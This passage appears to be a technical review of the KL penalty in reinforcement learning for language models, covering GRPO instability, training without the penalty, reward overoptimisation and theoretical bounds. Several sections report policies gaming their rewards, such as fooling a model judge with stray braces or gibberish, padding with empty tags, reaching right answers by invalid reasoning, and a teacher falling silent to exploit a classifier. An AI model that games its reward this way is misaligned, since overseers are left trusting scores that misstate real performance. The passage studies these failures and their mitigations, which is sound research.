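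Groups in which every response earns the same reward are common when each prompt has only five responses. If the policy solves a prompt 90% or 10% of the time, this happens in 59% of groups. With the penalty in the reward, each of these groups produces a full-sized update based entirely on the log-ratios, even when the policy is close to the reference model. An ordinary penalty weakens as the policy gets closer to the reference model, which lets training settle.

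Other explanations for the collapse fit the evidence less well. Stale samples are an unlikely cause because Yao and colleagues made four updates per batch, as did Shah and colleagues in the mini-batch run where k1 in the reward was stable. Long responses and using Qwen3 are not enough to cause it, since FRPO trained the same models at the same length without collapsing. The log-ratios of earlier tokens, which FRPO drops, are also an unlikely cause because RLOO keeps them and was stable.

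The strength and form of the failed penalty are harder to rule out as explanations. Yao and colleagues' formula for it uses k1, but their list of settings for the baselines gives neither β nor the estimator. If the runs used k3, Shah and colleagues' results suggest they would have collapsed even without normalisation. But in another test on the 1.7B model, Yao and colleagues replaced the log-ratios in FRPO's future sum with k3, which is close to putting k3 in the reward but outside the normalisation, and still reached 84.8% on MATH500. FRPO's listed β is a fifth of the smallest value at which Shah and colleagues saw a collapse with k3 in the reward, so a weak penalty may not cause a collapse even with the wrong gradient.

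Dividing penalised rewards by a standard deviation is not always harmful. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO-style methods commonly use the standard deviation of the whole batch. This stays large when all responses to one prompt earn the same reward, as long as other prompts in the batch have different results. Yao and colleagues also trained the 30B model with the penalty in the reward and GAE instead of group normalisation. They report that this worked less well than FRPO, but they do not report a collapse. Both cases suggest that the harm comes from dividing by the standard deviation within each group.

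A direct test would train the same model twice with k1 in GRPO's reward, once with the division by the standard deviation and once without it, and keep everything else fixed. Neither study did this. A third run could set a minimum for the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues propose for groups with nearly equal rewards. With a minimum of 0.1, the first of the four correct answers would have an advantage of 0.30 instead of 1.34. If the division causes the collapse, removing it should prevent the collapse, and setting a minimum should at least delay it.

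## Training reasoning models without the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which avoids the choice of where to place the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the penalty from GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-32B to an average of 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek's recipe had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many steps. In the same month, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO and also set β to zero. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs.

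Papers from 2026 differ on whether to use a penalty. Those that train without one include *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to choose how long to reason, *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which covers advanced science and mathematics questions, and *DeepTool* (2026), which covers reasoning with tools. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps GRPO's k3 penalty for mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* uses a penalty with β = 0.001 when it trains language models on grade-school word problems. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) penalises divergence from a teacher that it builds from the model itself and refreshes in phases.

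### Distance from the starting model

*DAPO* drops the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can diverge far from its starting point. But a model that does move far may not have needed to. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), a formula gives the smallest divergence that a given accuracy requires. If the reference model solves a prompt with probability a, a policy that solves it with probability s has a reverse KL of at least

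s · log(s/a) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − a))

As s approaches 1, this minimum approaches log(1/a). The same analysis gives the largest β at which the ideal policy still reaches a chosen accuracy.

| Reference model's success rate | Least KL for 90% success (nats) | Least KL for 100% success (nats) | Largest β that allows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
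| 0.1% | 5.89 | 6.91 | 0.11 |

Even when the reference model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, perfect accuracy requires only 6.9 nats of KL divergence from it, or 0.0007 nats per token in a 10,000-token response. Accuracy can therefore improve greatly under this objective even with β far above the 0.001 that many recipes use.

In practice, training moves the model further from the reference than necessary. It cannot raise the probability of correct responses without also changing the model's style, format and length, and the penalty applies to those changes too. Shah and colleagues got their best results on program prediction without a penalty, although at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. There were probably accurate policies close to the reference model that training had trouble finding.

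*Learning When to Think* argues more specifically that a penalty would discourage the model from exploring the behaviours its training should teach, such as answering quickly or stopping its reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does. However, the penalty has no effect on the first samples, because the policy and the reference model are then identical. It can only slow the increase in a new behaviour after that behaviour has begun to earn rewards. When k3 is in the loss, its weight levels off at 1, so a β of 0.001 is too small to slow that increase much.

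A strong model can still improve with the penalty in place. *iGRPO* kept a penalty and raised a 14-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score across six tests from 75.4 to 78.2. The results in *DAPO* do not isolate the penalty's effect. Its ablation table starts with ordinary GRPO at 30% on AIME 2024 and reaches 50% after five changes, none of which is removing the penalty.

### Rewards that are hard to exploit

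Liu, Chen and colleagues give a better reason for dropping the penalty. Earlier recipes kept the policy near the reference model partly because a learned reward model is reliable only there. A rule that compares the final answer with the known answer works equally well on any response.

This depends on what checks the answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged whether mathematical answers were correct. The policy learned to pass by writing a single opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text. Its real accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. A verifier of this kind has the same weakness as a reward model, so the original reason for the penalty still applies.

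Models can also exploit gaps in rule-based rewards. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about room layouts in videos. One version rewarded a format in which the model described what it saw before answering, but some responses passed the format check without containing any description. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its responses with extra empty tags. Their usual penalty, with β = 0.0001, was too weak to prevent this.

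Even a perfect answer check does not test the reasoning behind the answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that their models seldom solved. The model trained by reinforcement learning had answered six of these problems correctly, but only four had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the model before that training, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. A penalty would not fix the invalid reasoning, because the reference model also reaches correct answers that way.

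### Memory and computation

*Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of its two GPUs. At 16-bit precision, a reference model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. The reference model also has to process each response once to compute the log-probabilities of its tokens. This usually takes much less time than generating the response, because the tokens are processed in parallel instead of one at a time.

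The penalty requires almost no extra memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model, so the trainer needs no second copy. Liao and colleagues used LoRA with a penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* did the same in its word-problem runs. For developers who train all the weights on limited hardware, the extra memory can be a sufficient reason to omit the penalty, but it has no bearing on whether the penalty improves the model.

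### Runs with and without the penalty

Yue and colleagues compared GRPO without a penalty to GRPO with β = 0.001 in the loss. They used 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and eight responses per prompt. The two models had similar pass@1, but the penalised one had much lower pass@128.

This is the opposite of what a pull towards the reference model should do. Across the paper's experiments, the untrained models had lower pass@1 than the trained ones but overtook them when the number of attempts was large. Training without a penalty raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, a loss that a penalty preserving the reference model's behaviour should have reduced. The comparison covers only one coefficient, and the penalty was so weak that chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. The result is still evidence against assuming that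 a small β protects coverage.

Liao and colleagues, however, found that training easily collapsed without the penalty (β = 0), and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse. They suggest that the cause may be specific to visual-spatial questions.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO gets no reward gradient from groups with equal rewards. If a policy loses the required format and all 14 responses to a prompt earn nothing, only the penalty still provides a gradient that could restore the format. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients according to their recent size, so even a tiny penalty can move the weights once the reward gradients have faded. *DAPO* instead discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers.

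A penalty can also help just by limiting the damage from a harmful training run. *Where to Look* (2026) trained models to move a viewpoint until it matched a target. GRPO started from a model already trained on worked examples.

| Training | Success rate | Rate of badly timed stops |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| Then GRPO with β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Then GRPO with β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

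The larger penalty preserved more of the original ability, but the model with no reinforcement learning performed best. The reward or the training setup caused the damage, and a higher β only reduced it.

For the largest models, the evidence comes mostly from practical experience. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that performance in mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. In Yao and colleagues' 30B runs, the ordinary penalty likewise lowered every pass@16 score, but their 4B runs showed the opposite. No single value of β, including zero, is best for every model and subject.

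### What limits drift at β = 0

Without the penalty, the policy's movement is still limited because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train a model on text that it would almost never write. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to derive a bound on each update. It treats an update as an attempt to match a target distribution that gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. For small updates, the KL divergence of the updated policy from the current policy is no greater than that of the target from the current policy.

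Clipping adds a second limit. Zhu and colleagues show that for small steps, clipping keeps the divergence from the previous policy roughly proportional to the square of the clipping range. *DAPO* raises the upper limit from the usual 20% to 28% because a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% on each batch, but barely restricts a token already at 90%. This change increases the k3 estimate at the limit from about 0.018 to 0.033 nats.

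These limits are not strict. Clipping does not pull back a token's probability once it has passed the limit, and updates for other tokens can push it further. Both limits restrict only individual updates, not the total distance from the reference model. They also depend on fresh samples, which may be why Shah and colleagues' unpenalised runs became unstable when generation lagged behind training.

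The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move from their starting values. *DAPO* uses a learning rate of one millionth. With an optimiser such as Adam, each step then changes a weight by roughly that amount at most, so 1,000 steps can move it by at most about 0.001. Models usually store their weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which rounds off small changes. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00006, which takes about 60 steps in the same direction, before its stored value changes.

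Zhu and colleagues counted how many stored weights stayed exactly the same in published models and one of their own.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO, no penalty | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | 38.4% |

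The unpenalised DAPO run left almost as many weights unchanged as the GRPO run from the same base model. ProRL, which used a penalty and trained for much longer, left fewer unchanged than the shorter GRPO run on the same model. Training length may therefore affect how many weights change more than the penalty does, though these runs also used different data.

A weight can appear unchanged after training because its updates were too small to survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly avoided the weights that contribute most to each matrix's dominant patterns, while supervised fine-tuning altered those patterns much more. When they scrambled the structure of selected layers without changing what the model computed, updates in those layers no longer occurred in the usual places.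 The pretrained model's structure therefore helps determine where training changes it, with or without a penalty.

Another of their experiments shows that less drift is not always better. When they trained only the dominant weights, the policy's KL from the base model grew more slowly than in ordinary training, but the model also learned less well. Training the non-dominant weights together with the smallest weights, about 70% of the parameters in total, closely matched ordinary training in both drift and accuracy.

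Low-rank updates also restrict training, since the original weights stay frozen and the added matrices can represent only some changes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ordinary LoRA was fairly stable, but a variant that starts from the dominant directions often collapsed at high learning rates. Liao and colleagues' unpenalised runs collapsed even with LoRA, at a learning rate five to ten times that of DAPO.

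### What a binary reward leaves undecided

None of these limits determines which correct answers a model should prefer. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, however varied its answers are. Dymetman shows that an arbitrarily small penalty breaks this tie in principle.

Write ρ₊ for the reference model restricted to correct answers: wrong answers have probability zero, and right ones keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model is right with probability a, any policy π that is always right satisfies

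KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL(π ‖ ρ₊) + log(1/a)

The last term is the same for all such policies, so ρ₊ is the one closest to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches ρ₊. *Beyond the Last Loop* finds that, with a binary reward and exact optimisation, repeatedly refreshing its anchor leads to the same limit, the initial model restricted to correct answers.

In the earlier example with one wrong answer, A, and two right answers, the reference model gives B twice as often as C, and ρ₊ keeps that ratio. Unpenalised training does not. If each response has its own logit, the gradient for a right answer's logit is the answer's probability times the probability of being wrong. B therefore gains twice as fast as C at first, and its advantage grows as it becomes more common. Following the exact gradient gives these policies:

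| Policy | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| β = 0, partway through training | 10% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| β = 0, later in training | 1% | 92% | 7% | 14 to 1 |
| Limit of a vanishing penalty | 0% | 67% | 33% | 2 to 1 |

A small penalty would do little to prevent this within a realistic training run. When the policy is wrong 1% of the time, the reward gradient pushes the ratio of B to C up about 30 times as strongly as an exact reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.001 pushes it down. The penalty would outweigh the reward gradient only after wrong answers had become much rarer.

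When β is small, a slight loss of accuracy can also lower the objective more than a large loss of variety. Compare a policy that always answers B with one that keeps B and C at two to one but sometimes answers A. At β = 0.05, the varied policy has the higher objective as long as it is wrong less than about 2.8% of the time. At β = 0.001, the limit is about 0.04%. Dymetman argues that this matters because a language model may be unable to represent ρ₊ exactly. It can easily learn to repeat one correct response, but keeping many correct responses in the right proportions while excluding every wrong one is much harder.

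A toy model illustrates the problem. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. It chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot produce all nine correct sequences without also producing wrong ones.

| β | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
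| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

Dymetman attributes the collapse to how the objective rewards accuracy, but this explains only part of it. A policy that copies its first token twice is always right and can produce 000, 111 and 222. Producing all three in their reference proportions gives a smaller divergence than always producing 000, and therefore a higher objective at every positive β. The final concentration on 000 must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took, not from the optimum. A policy that could represent ρ₊ exactly also collapsed when Dymetman trained it with a small β, but less so when training began from a solution for a moderate β. This suggests starting with a larger penalty and lowering it gradually, though a model with 27 possible outputs is weak evidence about how well that would work for language models.

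Dymetman found another policy in the toy model that stays much closer to ρ₊ by minimising KL(ρ₊ ‖ π). But it is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. Preserving variety this way gives up nearly all the gain in accuracy, which few developers would accept.

Which correct answers a model favors matters little if a developer needs only one per prompt and accepts any valid solution. It matters more when users draw several samples, when a later stage of training depends on finding alternative solutions, or when correct responses differ in ways the checker ignores. In the last case, ρ₊ is not always the best target, because it keeps lucky guesses and sound solutions in the reference model's proportions. A developer who wants better reasoning has to reward sound reasoning directly.

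## What a small divergence guarantees and what it allows

A developer who keeps the penalty can measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Pinsker's inequality turns that measurement into a guarantee about behaviour. For any event, such as a correct answer or an insult to the user, the two models' probabilities on a prompt satisfy

|π(event) − ρ(event)| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence on a prompt is 0.1 nats, the probability of any event can change by at most 22 percentage points. The same limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, so accuracy on that prompt cannot fall by more than 22 points.

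This formula uses the KL of the whole response. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which gives a limit of 2.2 on the change in any probability. No probability can change by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative once the KL reaches 2 nats.

The guarantee also covers only prompts on which the KL is small, whereas training controls the average over the training prompts. If the KL is 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.01 nats, but the policy may behave completely differently on the rare prompts. The trainer doesn't compute the penalty on prompts that never appear in training, so whether the policy stays close to the reference model on those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

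### Rare behaviours

A limit on the absolute change in a probability still allows a very large relative change. Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour once in a million responses. The way to make it common with the least KL is to scale up the probability of every response that shows it by the same factor and scale down the rest. The formula for the least KL that a given accuracy requires then gives the highest probability the behaviour can reach within a given KL limit.

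| KL (nats) | Largest change under Pinsker's inequality | Highest probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 9.5% |
| 5 | No limit | 41% |
| 13.8 | No limit | 100% |

A single nat therefore allows the behaviour to become 95,000 times as common.

The reward determines whether training uses this freedom. If a reward model overrates the behaviour by 1 point and scores everything else equally, the ideal policy multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(1/β). The behaviour would appear in about 2% of responses at β = 0.1 and in 99.8% at β = 0.05. Doubling the reward error has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that keeps the behaviour rare under one error may do almost nothing under an error twice as large.

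### Does the penalty improve true reward?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether the penalty protects against such flaws or just slows training. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

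With d for the square root of KL(π ‖ ρ), and a and b for fitted constants, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Larger proxy reward models and more labels both improved the true reward.

Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty coefficient β did not measurably change the true reward at a given KL. The proxy reward at that KL was higher with a penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and true reward. They compare the penalty's effect on true reward to early stopping, and they set β to zero in all their other experiments. They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

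Gao and colleagues' comparison with best-of-n sampling shows that a KL limit chosen for one method doesn't suit another. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, which gives a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning reached the same reward only at a much higher KL, because some of the policy's drift is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues also note that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while the KL stays small.

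The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, using the formula for the ideal policy to convert log-ratios into rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the rise and fall also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward.

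More recent experiments found more favourable results for the penalty when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with no regularisation and with their own method, which penalises the size of the policy gradient to steer training towards regions where small changes in the model barely affect the reward. The results below are win rates for instruction following and accuracies for mathematics, all in per cent.

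| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

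The judge was a small language model that had access to the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty was useless or harmful.

Early stopping could explain the judge results, since true accuracy peaked early in the unpenalised run shown. The instruction-following results are harder to explain that way, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early with every method and the penalty still gained 6 to 9 points. However, they also searched for the best β, a setting that runs without a penalty don't have, so the extra tuning may account for some of the gain. I don't think these results overturn Gao and colleagues' finding, but they make it unsafe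 to assume that the penalty never does more than early stopping.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely as a hedge against some kinds of reward error. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether the hedge can fail this way depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0.

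They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, and scaling down the probabilities of all other responses. Each boosted response has a reward above t, so the average reward rises by about c or more, however large t is.

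The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, p = 1/t³, with a light one, p = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability raised to | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
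| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

By a second theorem, the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its reference level as the KL goes to zero. So if the error is heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, the policy's extra reward in that limit is all error, and its responses are on average no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the ideal policy's true value grow without bound.

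The theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that reward and KL are more likely to grow together than KL is to vanish. One obstacle to finding a bad policy is that training cannot reinforce a response the policy never samples, although it might reach one through a series of more likely steps. A run that draws five million responses will probably sample a one-in-a-million exploit a few times, but the exploits in the table's third row have a combined probability of one in a trillion.

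A bounded reward removes the problem. If an answer check returns 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a tiny KL allows only a small gain. Strictly speaking, any model with a maximum response length has bounded rewards, because it can write only finitely many responses, but the theorem is still a useful warning if the largest rewards are extreme enough. Clipping those rewards can be harmful, though. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, it would teach a stock-trading agent to ignore huge gains and losses.

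The reward models tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found a sequence with an unusually high score, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03.

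Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found, so it still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value, because the features that a reward model wrongly rewards may also make a response worse. That seems right for the brackets and HTML tags, which replaced a solution. If the errors do depend on true value, light tails give much less protection than the positive theorem suggests.

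### Penalising the ratio itself

The KL tolerates rare, extreme changes because it averages the logarithm of π/ρ. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

1 + χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], with y sampled from π

When training raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 9.5%, the KL divergence from the reference model is 1 nat, but the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's responses, is about 9,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows why this average is the relevant quantity in offline preference learning, where developers have only a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference model's responses.

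Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. The comparisons can make e² small on average over the reference model's responses, but the policy writes different ones. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ρ[(π/ρ) · |e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²(π ‖ ρ)) · √(E_ρ[e²])

In the one-in-a-million example, a typical error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses could therefore become an average error of up to 9.5 on the policy's responses. A chi-squared penalty discourages exactly this loss of reliability. A small KL gives no comparable bound, because a response can have a ratio of 95,000 and still add little to the KL.

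Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average ratio for that other policy. Given enough comparisons, the trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. For KL-based methods such as DPO, the known guarantees depend on the largest C among all the policies that training could produce.

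The ideal policies differ in the same way. With rewards between 0 and 1, the combined penalty lets a response's probability grow by at most a factor of roughly 1 + 1/β, while the KL penalty alone allows exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

The main example from Huang and colleagues has one safe response, worth 0.5, that the reference model gives half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.05% each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other responses are worth 0. In about 14% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears, so the reward model may pick the worthless one as the best. If it does, at β = 0.05 the ideal KL-penalised policy gives that worthless response 96% of the time, while the policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5% of the time. Raising β to 0.145 largely fixes the problem here, and the KL-penalised policy then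 gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no β works.

They tested χPO, their version of DPO, on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

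χPO is much more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training, but at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass the two methods are almost equal. Its policies also had a lower KL from the reference model at the same β, so part of the advantage is simply a stronger penalty.

The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, a model able to represent the ideal policy, and comparisons drawn from the reference model. It is less informative about training in which people keep labelling the policy's new responses, because fresh labels correct the reward model where the policy has moved. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses a learned reward applied to changing responses, and its bounds have separate terms for the resulting error, the error from limited sampling, and the error from clipping the KL estimate.

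Penalising large ratios also helps with heavy tails. In the example with p = 1/t³, the exploit's average ratio rises from about 10,000 at t = 100 to 100,000 at t = 1,000, so more extreme exploits receive a larger penalty rather than a smaller one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes the logarithm of the average ratio. At a fixed Rényi divergence, the gain in reward stays finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The theorem does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t³, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, the gain is finite there too when the chi-squared divergence is fixed.

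Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO after raising the reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which kept their order but stretched the extremes. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under the Rényi penalties, it levelled off. The same pattern appeared without any stretching when the policy attacked a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. But they used β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than the KL between the same two policies. The Rényi penalties were therefore stronger as well as different in form, and a fair comparison would also tune β for the KL penalty.

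### An imperfect copy of a trusted policy

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the assumption made so far that the reference model is safe. A language model learns to imitate people, so the reference model ρ only approximates some trusted human behaviour τ. A developer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but can at best make two other divergences small: KL(τ ‖ ρ), by training the reference model well, and KL(π ‖ ρ), by using the penalty.

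KL has no triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to the trusted people and still be far from the trusted people. Suppose the trusted people (τ) never take some action, and the imitator (ρ) matches them except that it takes the action once in a million times, because its data cannot rule it out. KL(τ ‖ ρ) is then about one millionth of a nat. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator can take that action 9.5% of the time, which makes its KL from the trusted people infinite.

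Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst for simple behaviours in new situations. Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs and then maximises reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the switch needs L extra bits of code, the imitator must keep at least a 2^(−L) share of its belief on programs that switch.

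A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL of at most L bits, or 0.69 · L nats, however long it keeps maximising reward. If L were 20 bits, the limit would be about 14 nats, roughly the KL needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

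In one experiment, the pretrained language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the reference model and also played a student, while a trained policy played the teacher. The policy earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and the experiment capped the policy's KL divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also fell silent, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which the reference model itself predicted more of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 85% with the 10-nat policy.

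Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL instead of the KL per token. This agrees with Pinsker's inequality, which also depends on the total.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a policy can incur the divergence penalty once, when it enters a simple pattern that the reference model will then continue. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that policies earning nearly the highest possible reward are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the sentiment score. They also didn't measure the distance from human behaviour. Their estimate that fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 would have such a silent teacher is plausible but a guess.

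The theorem's assumptions are further from practice because they account for a program's length but not its running time. "Search for the plan with the highest reward" is a short instruction, but no language model could search exhaustively while choosing a token, so a real reference model need not give the resulting plan a probability anywhere near 2^(−L). A complicated harmful plan might require a divergence of hundreds of nats, compared with 20 for silence. As with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that a bad policy exists within the divergence limit.

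In another respect, practice is less safe than the theorem. The theorem's KL limit covers everything the agent will ever do, whereas ordinary training averages the KL over separate responses, so a policy can diverge far from the reference model on rare prompts. Pretraining text also contains plenty of behaviour that nobody would trust, and even a perfect imitator would reproduce it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the model asks a person for help. If the set includes the true explanation, this reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so KL(π ‖ τ) cannot exceed π's KL divergence from the cautious model. The penalty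 would then provide the protection developers want. But nobody knows how to compute such a model at scale, and an agent kept close to it would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

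## Whether the penalty protects pretraining knowledge

Reinforcement learning usually covers a narrow set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or customer requests, while pretraining gives a model abilities in many other areas. The trainer computes the penalty only on the training prompts. Whether the penalty also preserves the model's knowledge of history or its ability to translate French depends on how far changes learned on one kind of prompt spread to others.

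### A stronger penalty or more pretraining text

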